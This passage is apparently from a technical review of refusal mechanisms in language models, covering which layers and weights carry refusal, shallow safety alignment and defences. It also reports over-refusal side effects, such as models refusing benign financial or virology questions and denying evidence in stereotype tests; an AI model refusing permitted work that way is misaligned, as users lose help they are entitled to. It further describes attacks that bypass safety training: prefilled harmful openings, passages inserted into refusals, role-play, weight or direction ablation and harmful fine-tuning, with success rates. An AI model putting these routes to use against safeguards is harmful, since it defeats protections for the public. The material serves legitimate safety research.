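Role-play attacks can be used to test the effect of a persona without adding it artificially. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied them in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that uses a different mechanism in place of attention. Suppressing the persona direction was not enough to restore refusal in that model, as 79.5% of attacks still succeeded. Strengthening the refusal direction lowered this to 38.0%, and doing both lowered it to 17.5%. The study also measured a persona direction in Llama-3.1-8B, which had a cosine similarity of +0.65 with refusal. Zhong and Li found −0.18, so the two studies probably used the term "persona" for different things.

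The persona experiment still shows that a change at layer 20 could prevent Llama's refusal, even though the earlier layers had run normally when it computed the first token of its reply. Whatever those layers had done towards refusing was therefore not yet final.

### Evidence for the middle of the network

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights that safety training changes. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, but only one had been through safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how often the hybrid refused 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks. The safety-trained model refused all of these prompts, and its counterpart answered them.

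| Weights copied | Refusals out of 90, Qwen-based pair | Refusals out of 90, Llama-based pair |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward weights | 63 | 42 |
| All attention weights | 17 | 5 |
| First half of the layers | 29 | 30 |
| Second half of the layers | 38 | 2 |
| Five middle layers | 21 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 13 | 0 |

On every benchmark, copying the feed-forward weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. Part of this difference may come from copying more of the model, since Llama-3.1-8B has about four times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights.

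Zong and colleagues then copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that increased refusals most. They ran this search once for each of the six combinations of model pair and benchmark, and layers 8 to 11 came first every time. But the blocks' effects did not simply add up, because in five of the six searches, adding a further block sometimes reduced refusals.

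If safety training worked mainly by adding a suppressor to the last layers, copying those layers should have transferred more refusals than it did. The test isn't decisive, because a late suppressor might depend on a signal that only the trained middle layers supply. Also, in the Qwen-based pair, copying the second half of the layers transferred more refusals than copying the first half, so this pair fits a mid-network account less well than the Llama-based pair does.

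*C-ΔΘ* (2026) found different layers by using gradients to estimate which feed-forward weights contribute most to refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It selected weights mainly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with few in between. Copying weights identifies changes that are enough to make another model refuse, whereas gradients estimate which weights the finished model depends on. The results can differ if training changed the middle layers to make better use of what the early and final layers already did.

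### Separate weights for harmful answers and for refusals

The race model requires a go process and a stop process that can vary separately. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and of Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, excluded the weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the largest remaining contributors to zero. These were only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

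The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and began each reply with the opening of a compliant answer. Zeroing the weights lowered Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04. The model might simply have been refusing more readily, so they also tested models with refusal disabled. In that test, Llama's score on new requests still fell from 0.67 to 0.35. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights, matched for size and location, had almost no effect.

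The altered Llama could still recognize harmful requests, and it explained why they were harmful almost as well as before, scoring 4.2 out of 5 instead of 4.6. Zeroing a different set of weights had the reverse effect, removing refusals while leaving the model able to write harmful answers. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and often take it as evidence that two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

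The separation wasn't perfect. After losing its harmful-generation weights, Llama labelled 32% of benign requests as harmful, compared with 2% before. It also refused 70% of benign questions about financial advice, up from 2%. Some of the weights that help produce harmful answers therefore also seem to hold refusal back.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study found an overlap of only 0.02% between two sets of weights that both remove refusal and were identified by different methods. The figure therefore doesn't measure how separate refusal is from harmful generation. One set is also about 2,600 times as large as the other. If "overlap" means shared weights as a fraction of all the weights in either set, as it does elsewhere in the study, it could not exceed about 0.04%, and 0.02% would mean that around half of the smaller set lay inside the larger one.

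The more relevant comparison is between the weights for producing harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it. No two of these sets shared more than 3.3% of their combined weights. This supports the idea that the mechanisms are separate, but not that they compete, because they could be separate whether or not a harmful answer is already forming when the model refuses.

Orgad and colleagues identified the harmful-generation weights from answers that models wrote after losing the ability to refuse. If late suppression is correct, the same weights should also be active during an ordinary refusal, at least until the last layers. Measuring how much they contribute when a model refuses a request would test this directly.

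The study is also relevant to where refusal happens, because the researchers looked for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which zeroing refusal weights worked as well as zeroing them in all layers.

| Model | Layers sufficient to remove refusal | Total layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11 to 15 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 24 to 29 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40 to 46 | 64 |

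No such short run existed for harmful generation. In Llama, the researchers had to alter half the network to get the full effect, and in the two Qwen models even half was not enough.

This is better evidence than the weight-copying experiment against a stop process confined to the last layers, because it tests what a finished model needs. All three runs end before the last quarter of the network. However, the search stopped after finding one sufficient run, so others may exist. Weights in the middle could also still control refusal by sending a signal to the last layers.

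### Refusal before safety training

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests even without safety training. On one set of harmful queries, Llama-3-8B refused 48%, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35% and Mistral-7B-v0.1 refused 16%. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the text used to train Qwen's base models included refusals.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these refusals. They left the models' weights unchanged and trained a filter to divide the feed-forward neurons into two groups. One group had to produce refusals by itself, and the other had to produce harmful answers without the first. The resulting refusal circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons. On queries from a different dataset, each circuit alone refused every query, and the rest of the model refused none.

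A refusal rate of 100% on harmful queries doesn't show that the circuit recognizes harm, since a circuit that refused everything would achieve the same rate. Removing the circuit is more informative. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the models answered 33% to 48% of requests with the circuit intact and 88% to 91% with it removed. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

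Even this control leaves some doubt, because the search favoured circuits whose removal made the model comply, while the random neurons were not chosen for their effect. Choosing neurons can act as a form of training, so a more demanding control would use the same search to look for circuits whose removal produces an unrelated behaviour that the base model does not show.

Separate searches in the same model found different circuits that could each produce refusals but overlapped by only 26% on average. This redundancy could explain why methods for locating refusal often disagree.

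Yu and colleagues then followed Llama-3-8B through the early part of safety training. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints was 98% at first and had fallen to 78% after 20 checkpoints. Some of this overlap came from the method, because each search started from the previous circuit. Still, the results suggest that safety training may strengthen a mechanism that already exists. The weight-copying experiment also suggests this, because a model without safety training could refuse after receiving only part of a safety-trained model's weights.

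Training also seems to reorganize how a model produces harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues applied their method to successive versions of OLMo-3-7B with refusal disabled. After supervised training, they could reduce harmful answers by only 38.5% without the model losing more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on factual questions. After a later stage, which trained the model to prefer some responses over others, the reduction was 94.1%. Refusal training could therefore make harmful answers easier to separate from other abilities even if it doesn't teach the model to cancel them.

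### Deciding to refuse and expressing the refusal

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Reblitz-Richardson found that, from layer 16 onward, removing harmful content no longer consistently affected refusal, while Zhong and Li could still prevent a refusal by intervening at layer 20. Both results make sense if the model computes the decision to refuse by the middle of the network and later layers turn that decision into words.

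In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced a possible link between the two stages in experiments on political censorship and harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, an attention head at layer 17 responded to sensitive content, and later heads, including several in layers 22 and 23, strengthened the signal to refuse. Switching off the layer 17 head weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. Frank found the same order in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

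These heads are only a small part of the mechanism. Swapping the layer 17 head's activity changed Frank's measure of the model's preference for an ordinary answer by about 1% of the gap between sensitive and ordinary prompts. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 prompts after losing the corresponding head, and 18 of 30 after an intervention on 26 heads.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise found that the most influential single heads in a Llama model, all in layers 29 and 30, reversed only 3 of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Copying activity into all 15 tested heads reversed none of 10 refusals of harmful requests. Changing the whole residual stream at layer 30 worked much better, reducing mistaken refusals from 55% to about 18%.

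The clearest evidence for separate stages comes from Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) took harmful requests that the model had answered and added a harmfulness direction to the model's internal activity each time it generated a token. The model then refused 93% of these requests when the direction was added at layer 8, but only 29% when it was added at layer 14. A random direction of the same size, added at layer 10, produced refusals in about 13% of cases.

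But the components that contributed most to the refusal words were in the last layer, layer 18. The change in activity during a refusal was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. When Kompella and Mahajan added that direction at layer 10 while the model computed a single token, the refusal word became more likely for a few layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output. The signal seems to need several tokens to produce a refusal, so in this model the two stages are separated by tokens as well as by layers. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had late components that promoted refusal, but it didn't write out its reasoning, so Kompella and Mahajan couldn't use it to test the role of generation.

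In Sarvam-30B, the last layers held back the refusal, which resembles late suppression with the roles reversed. Attention in layer 18 counteracted the refusal words, and halving its output turned 54% of the harmful answers into refusals while adding a refusal on only 1 of 35 benign prompts. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a small group of attention heads in reasoning models that also counteract refusal.

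Experiments have not yet shown that either stage suppresses a harmful answer that had already formed. Recognizing harm in the middle layers could divert the model before it forms such an answer. The late components that Kompella and Mahajan identified raise the scores of refusal words, which could make a refusal outscore a compliant opening without suppressing that opening. Frank's measure subtracts the score of an ordinary answer from the score of a refusal, so it can't distinguish a head that lowers the ordinary answer's score from one that raises the refusal's.

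## How safety training changes the first words of a response

Researchers can intervene on a finished model to find out what its refusals depend on, and compare it with its base version to find out what safety training changed. Qi and colleagues made this comparison in the study that introduced the term "shallow safety alignment". Others had noticed similar patterns, but Qi and colleagues used them to explain several kinds of attack.

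### Measuring what training changed

Qi and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the safety-trained model gives token i the probability P(i) and the base model gives it Q(i), the divergence is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions move apart. Suppose a reply can only begin with "I" or "Sure". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and safety training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Now suppose the reply already begins "Sure, here is" and the next token is either "a" or "the". The base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence is then only about 0.007.

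Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards to answer 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. The base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B then predicted each next token of these answers. For both pairs, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later on, when the safety-trained model predicted much the same words as the base model.

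Another of their experiments shows why changing a few words can be enough. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training therefore only has to make the opening likely, and Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

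### Harmful answers that have already begun

If training leaves the later tokens mostly unchanged, a safety-trained model should continue a harmful answer that someone else has started. Llama-2-7B-Chat normally gave no harmful answers on this benchmark, but when the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of one, it gave a harmful answer 42% of the time. The rate rose to 52% with 10 tokens, 56% with 20 and 57% with 40.

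In the race model, too, a response is harder to stop the further along it is. But in that model failures to stop approach 100% as the stop-signal delay grows, whereas here they level off below 60%. Some of the remaining 43% may not be successful stops, because even the base model gave harmful answers to only 69% of the instructions.

The comparison with a late stop signal is also loose, because the request makes the harm clear from the beginning. The researchers changed how much of the response already existed, which is more like moving a participant's finger partway to the key than delaying the tone.

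A harmful passage can also have this effect later in a response. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, inserted a short one partway through an ordinary refusal and had the model continue from there. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. This is hard to describe as a race, because the model had already written part of a refusal, so the stop process had apparently won. Yet a few words were enough to restart the harmful answer. The model's next words seem to depend more on the latest text than on which process finished first.

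### Why the later words change so little

Qi and colleagues trace shallow alignment to both stages of training. In the supervised stage, people write the example responses, and they don't naturally write one that starts a burglary guide and then refuses to continue. In reinforcement learning, training scores responses that the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, there are few chances to correct what would follow a harmful opening.

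Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical version of the argument for reinforcement learning. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the whole response given its first t tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. Young proves that position t contributes

Gₜ = E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens))]

to the gradient of expected harm, which determines how training adjusts the weights. The covariance is over the possible choices of token yₜ. If all of them lead to the same expected harm, it is zero, and the position contributes nothing.

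Suppose expected harm is 0.01 if a response starts with "I" and 0.9 if it starts with "Sure". The choice between them greatly affects expected harm, so training changes it. If expected harm then stays at 0.9 whichever token follows "Sure", an objective that only penalizes harm gives no reason to change that token. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual training objective, so more data or better optimization would not remove it.

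The gradient for later tokens is zero only if the early tokens fully determine how harmful the response will be. A model that sometimes breaks off a burglary guide at the tenth token doesn't meet this condition, so its later tokens would receive a weak signal. Young proves that the signal shrinks as a token's influence on expected harm shrinks, but the proof concerns an idealized objective and doesn't measure how early in a response harm is determined in real models.

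Lyu and colleagues offer a different explanation for supervised training and direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They argue that after "I cannot", the base model can already predict much of the rest of a refusal, so it has little to learn from the later words. They tested this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off.

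However, their proof assumes that this probability gets close to 1, and they describe values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At a probability of 0.5, supervised training still pushes a token's logit up half as hard as it would at a probability near zero, although pushes from differently worded refusals can cancel out. The measurements therefore suggest that the model learns less at later positions, but not that it learns nothing there.

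*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration to how text prediction works. Early tokens influence all later predictions, while the signal from later tokens has to pass through a longer context. But this can't fully explain shallow safety, because the same is true of ordinary training, which does teach models to write long, coherent answers.

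The most direct measurements come from undoing safety training. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest for the first few tokens, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates. They then repeated the training with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions at the first five positions and a weak one for later positions. This model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalties. Protecting the first few tokens preserved most of the safety behaviour, which suggests that little of it lies deeper in the response.

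### Why shallow alignment is not evidence of late suppression

The number of tokens a safety behaviour covers doesn't show which layers produce it. The KL divergence can't show this either, because it compares the models' predictions only after the last layer.

The gradient analyses show which tokens drive the learning but not which layers change. A correction to the first token passes back through the whole network and can alter any layer. When Zong and colleagues copied weights from safety-trained models, the middle layers transferred refusals better than the last ones.

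Supplying a harmful opening also doesn't show whether the model had already formed the burglary guide, because the supplied words may have caused it to form. The model may still detect the harm while it writes, as Chua and colleagues found.

A researcher could connect the two kinds of depth by tracking harmful tokens through the layers at several positions in a response. If late suppression explains shallow alignment, the last layers should lower the probability of these tokens at the first position and stop by around the tenth. If the harmful tokens never rank highest in any layer at the first position, shallow alignment must have another cause.

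### Where reasoning models settle a refusal

A reasoning model writes many tokens before its answer, so its first word doesn't have to determine whether it refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested whether the reasoning affects the outcome in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers generated five chains of reasoning and then five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain varied less in whether they refused than answers from different chains, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was complete.

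To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, the researchers took 32 prompts for which different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and regenerated the rest ten times from each point. The first sentence often settled the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, while in GPT-OSS-20B it became fixed more gradually.

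Small differences in that first sentence could determine whether the model complied. In one example, where the prompt asked for help with identity theft, the answers scored 0.98 for compliance on a scale from 0 to 1 when the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and 0 when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". In a second model that had learned from the same teacher model, the same openings led to similar scores of 1.00 and 0.13.

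The first wording presents identity theft as a problem to solve and the second as another person's request, which may explain part of the difference. This can't be the full explanation, because a third opening, in which the model was "trying to figure out" how to educate someone about identity theft, scored only 0.18 in the Llama-based model.

These prompts are unusual because the researchers chose them for their varied outcomes. A separate analysis of models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families predicted refusal fairly well before the models began reasoning, with scores of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Both results could be true if most requests are clear-cut and the reasoning matters mainly for borderline ones.

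Reasoning the model has already written can also support a refusal, much as a supplied opening supports a harmful answer. In the steering experiment in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steering reversed at most 39% of refusals when the original reasoning was kept, but 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the same steering.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately uses this by training a model to write a short assessment and a decision before it responds. The KL divergence from the version without this training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then gradually disappears. The safety behaviour is still confined to a small part of the output, but it no longer depends on the first words of a refusal.

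### When late layers hold back the refusal

In some reasoning models, the last layers do the opposite of what late suppression predicts. *First Token Matters* compared three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. The researchers measured a refusal signal using refusal directions found in the chat models. On harmful requests, the signal was partly similar in both kinds of model while they read the prompt. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

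In the logit lens results mentioned earlier, deep layers made words like "Okay" more likely and refusal words like "Sorry" less likely. The researchers report that, at the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 55%, "Alright" 45% and "I" almost zero.

The researchers measured how far the refusal words fell in rank, which doesn't show whether the layers actively suppress them. If only "Okay" and "Alright" overtook "Sorry", it would fall just two places, and that would be competition rather than suppression.

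The effect may also have little to do with whether the prompt is harmful. These models learned to begin their reasoning with words like "Okay", and in the Llama-based model the refusal signal dropped on harmless prompts too. "Okay" is therefore a poor sign that a reasoning model will comply, since it may only begin reasoning that ends in a refusal.

The first word of the reasoning affects how often the answer is harmful. Forcing the reasoning to begin with "Safety" reduced harmful answers from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based model and from 49% to 20% in a Qwen-based one. But all the openings in this experiment mentioned safety, so the results don't separate the effect of removing "Okay" from the effect of adding a reminder. Testing a neutral opening would have allowed that comparison.

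The researchers turned this into a remedy called SafeToken, a learned vector that they insert just before the reasoning begins. It reduced harmful answers to 2.2% and 4.8% in the same two models. But it also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 5% to 12% in the Llama-based model and from 13% to 37% in the Qwen-based one, and it worked less well against prompts designed to get around safety training. SafeToken leaves the model's existing weights unchanged, so it makes refusal more likely without removing any harmful knowledge.

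### Training models to recover

The most obvious remedy for shallow alignment is to add the examples that training lacks, in which a response begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches abruptly to a refusal. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples built from 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of these examples the refusal came immediately, and in the rest it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness.

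| Attack | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General usefulness fell only slightly. The retrained model won 49.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%. The KL divergence also increased at later token positions, so the training did extend the alignment further into the response. But further training on harmful data could still restore the harmful answers. We would expect this if recovery training strengthens the refusal but leaves the model able to write a burglary guide.

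Lyu and colleagues found that this protection doesn't transfer well. They trained one version of the model to recover from harmful openings and another to recover from harmful passages inserted into a refusal. The training passages were 50 tokens long, and they tested both versions with passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Training | Harmful answers after a harmful opening | After an inserted passage |
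|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals only | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from openings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from inserted passages | 7–21% | 3–6% |

In both recovery-trained versions, the failure rate rose to about 21% when the harmful opening was 100 tokens long. The models had learned to recover from openings like those in training, but did so less reliably when the openings were longer.

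As a more general solution, Young proposes penalizing the model at every position for failing to produce a recovery word such as "Sorry" after a harmful beginning. Beyond the point where harm is settled, the optimal model under this penalty adds a fixed amount, β, to the base model's log-odds of a recovery word. If the base model has a 1% chance of recovering and β is 5, the chance rises to about 60%. Developers can weaken the penalty at later positions to limit its side effects. If each token's penalty is 5% smaller than the last, β falls from 5 to about 0.4 by the fiftieth token, where the model has only a 1.5% chance of recovering.

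In Young's solution, the penalty raises the probability of the recovery words and leaves the relative probabilities of all other words unchanged. A harmful word therefore becomes less likely relative to "Sorry" but not relative to unrelated words, so the output shows competition from the recovery words without specific inhibition of harmful ones. A real network could still produce the same output by suppressing harmful words in some layers and offsetting that suppression in others, but the objective doesn't require it.

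### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Refusals can also be fragile because they depend on too few neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) addresses this with a method called ABS-Align. The method first finds the neurons that respond most differently to harmful requests and similar harmless ones. It then trains the model to refuse while switching these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, so the rest of the network has to learn to refuse without them. Finally, it switches the original neurons back on, which gives the model additional ways to refuse.

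Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models. The first two result columns below show the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled when the wording disguised or justified the request.

| Model | Attack removes neurons | Attack removes the refusal direction | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
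| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

In the attacks on neurons, the researchers searched the retrained model again for neurons to remove, so the improvement isn't just due to the attacker targeting neurons found in the original model. The training also contained no reworded requests, which makes the results in the last column more impressive.

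The measured side effects were small. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma and stayed the same or fell in the other models. These refusal rates may be too low, because the training included 150 prompts from the same set as the 100 test prompts. On a test of common sense, Gemma's score fell from 60.3 to 58.0, while Llama-3-8B's rose slightly.

ABS-Align strengthens refusal and doesn't try to remove harmful answers. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko kept the first and last layers fixed during training, so the model learned the new protection without any change to the last layer's weights, although that layer might still help carry out a refusal that begins earlier. The study excluded attacks that retrain the model on harmful data, which would be a harder test of whether harmful answers remain available.

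### Keeping or removing hazardous knowledge

Token inoculation deliberately keeps the harmful answer in the model. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, continued pretraining existing assistant models on biology texts, placing a special token before each sentence automatically rated as hazardous. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. The company running the model never supplies the token, so users should get the refusal.

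They compared this with ordinary refusal training and with unlearning, which edits the weights to make hazardous knowledge inaccessible. The main unlearning method was RMU. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Hazardous biology | General biology, virology and non-science subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
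| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 22.9% | 72.7% |

The unlearned model did nearly as well as the inoculated one on these questions, but it behaved differently when it had to write its own answers, refusing only 0.4% of the hazardous questions and answering 91% incorrectly. Wrong answers can still contain dangerous details. At least one of three AI judges found usable details in 13.8% of the unlearned model's responses and 45% of the original model's. The figure was 6.9% for token inoculation, even though that method is designed to preserve the knowledge that unlearning tries to remove.

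In the written test, the model trained with token inoculation refused 30% of legitimate virology questions, none of which the original model had refused. The method also depends on keeping the weights from users. Typing the token into a request didn't release the answers, but someone who controlled the software could put it at the start of the model's reply, where the model had been trained to respond to it.

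Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data comes closest to preventing the harmful response from forming, because the model never learns to write it. Lee and colleagues object that developers would have to retrain the model whenever their definition of hazardous text changed, and that filtering also deprives the model of useful knowledge in related fields. They also cite earlier work suggesting that models with less exposure to harmful text can be harder to align.

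Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous examples from 30% to 100%, which changed how much hazardous knowledge the model retained. Models that retained more tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing legitimate ones (a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs). Lee and colleagues suggest that whether the model refuses depends on the answer it would otherwise give.

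If so, some form of the answer would have to exist before the refusal, as late suppression requires. But a model that has learned more about dangerous biology may simply be better at recognizing dangerous questions, which it could do without forming an answer.

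## Late correction in behaviours other than refusal

Unlike refusal, many other behaviours involve a choice between two known answers, so researchers can track which one scores higher at each layer. If training generally controlled a model's behaviour through late suppression, the suppression should also appear when a model avoids a stereotype, does not repeat a user's mistake or answers "I don't know".

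### A wrong preference that later layers correct

In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on short questions with a right and a wrong answer. The models often leaned towards the wrong answer partway through the network, before later layers shifted them towards the right one. Deng calls this the wrong-dip. It concerns correctness rather than safety, because although some questions touch on topics such as harm or deception, none asks for harmful help that the models could refuse.

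The main set contains 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in a detail that reverses the answer, such as the word "not". Suppose context A states that Maria may enter a building, context B states that she may not, and the model has to answer "yes" or "no". At each layer l, the logit lens gives a margin for each context, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Deng then subtracts one margin from the other:

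DiD(l) = margin in A − margin in B

The difference-in-differences (DiD) is the margin in A minus the margin in B. If the final margins are 3 in A and −2 in B, the model has answered both correctly and the final DiD is 5. If the margins at a middle layer are 1 and 2, the DiD there is −1. The size of the dip is the furthest the DiD moves against its final sign between 25% and 90% of the way through the network.

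The subtraction removes any general preference for "yes", but it also means a dip doesn't show which answer ranked first. In the example, "yes" leads in both contexts at the middle layer, and the DiD is negative only because "yes" leads by more in the context where it is wrong.

To check whether the dip was an artefact of the lens, Deng moved activations from the middle layers into a neutral prompt and looked at which answer the model then favoured. The transplanted activations pushed models towards the wrong answer, but in some models much less than the lens had suggested. In Llama, the dip was 0.72 with the lens and only 0.023 with the transplant. The transplant tests only what one position contains, so the right answer could already exist at an earlier position and reach the final one later.

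The correction usually comes well before the last layers, although Deng calls it a late rescue. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the last layer at which the DiD had the wrong sign was typically 55% to 59% of the way through the network. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, it was 34% of the way through.

Instruction tuning affects the dip differently in different models. In Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters, the dip on the transplant measure was 0.14 to 0.18 larger in the tuned version than in the base version. It was 0.06 larger in Mistral-7B and 0.03 smaller in Llama-3-8B. All of these models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so the difference was not visible in their answers.

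### Damaging the layers and training the dip away

If some answers depend on later layers to correct them, damaging those layers should affect those answers most. Deng replaced the feed-forward weights in the late layers of small Qwen2.5 models with simpler approximations. The models were 3 to 7 times as likely to change their answers on questions with large dips in the intact model as on questions with small dips. When Deng instead stored all the weights at lower precision, the dip did not predict which answers changed.

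In another test, Deng removed everything that the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. The removal changed 11% of answers in the third of questions with the largest dips and none in the third with the smallest. On another task, about who did what to whom, these figures were 29% and 3%. The last layers matter for a minority of answers, and the dip helps identify which ones.

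However, the dip also predicted some failures after damage to the middle layers. Pruning the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B mostly changed answers that had larger dips, as did compressing the middle layers on the who-did-what task. A large dip may therefore indicate that damage to several parts of the model can change the answer, not specifically that the last layers correct it.

Deng also trained models to avoid the dip by adding a penalty whenever the logit lens favoured the wrong answer between 30% and 85% of the way through the network. The table gives the size of the dip on the transplant measure, which the training did not directly optimize.

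| Model | Untrained | Trained on answers only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |

The penalty cut the dip by 67% and 70%, while training on answers alone made it much larger. Both training methods brought accuracy to between 99.6% and 100%. After Deng compressed the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, it answered 94% of questions correctly when trained with the penalty and 87% when trained on answers alone. The penalty's advantage was statistically clear in two of three training runs.

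The two training methods therefore produced equally good answers with very different internal activity. The same could be true of refusal training, but Deng's experiments don't test this.

### When a safety habit overrides the evidence

Training against stereotypes can lead a model to deny what it has just read. *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes parents choosing between two babysitters, a man and a transgender woman. According to the text, one has been a bad influence on the children, and the parents don't trust this person. When that person was the man, GPT-5.5 agreed that he was untrustworthy with children, but when it was the transgender woman, the model answered "no" and warned against generalizing from gender identity.

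The researchers built 2,032 such pairs and tested 25 models. When a model answered correctly about the comparison person, it failed on the person from the stereotyped group 4.7% to 18.9% of the time. Human annotators never made this error. Adding a sentence such as "It is not okay to assume [the stereotype]" made the error more common in every model, by up to 64 percentage points.

This is the closest parallel to late suppression in a safety-related behaviour, because a trained caution appears to override an answer that the evidence supports. To look for the override, the researchers applied the logit lens to 30 failures per model from the experiment with the added sentence, and counted how often "yes", the correct answer, led at an intermediate layer before the model answered "no". They also switched off the ten attention heads most closely linked to the effect.

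| Model | "Yes" led at an intermediate layer | Failures corrected without the ten heads | Control answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87% | 83% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 97% | 17% | 87% |

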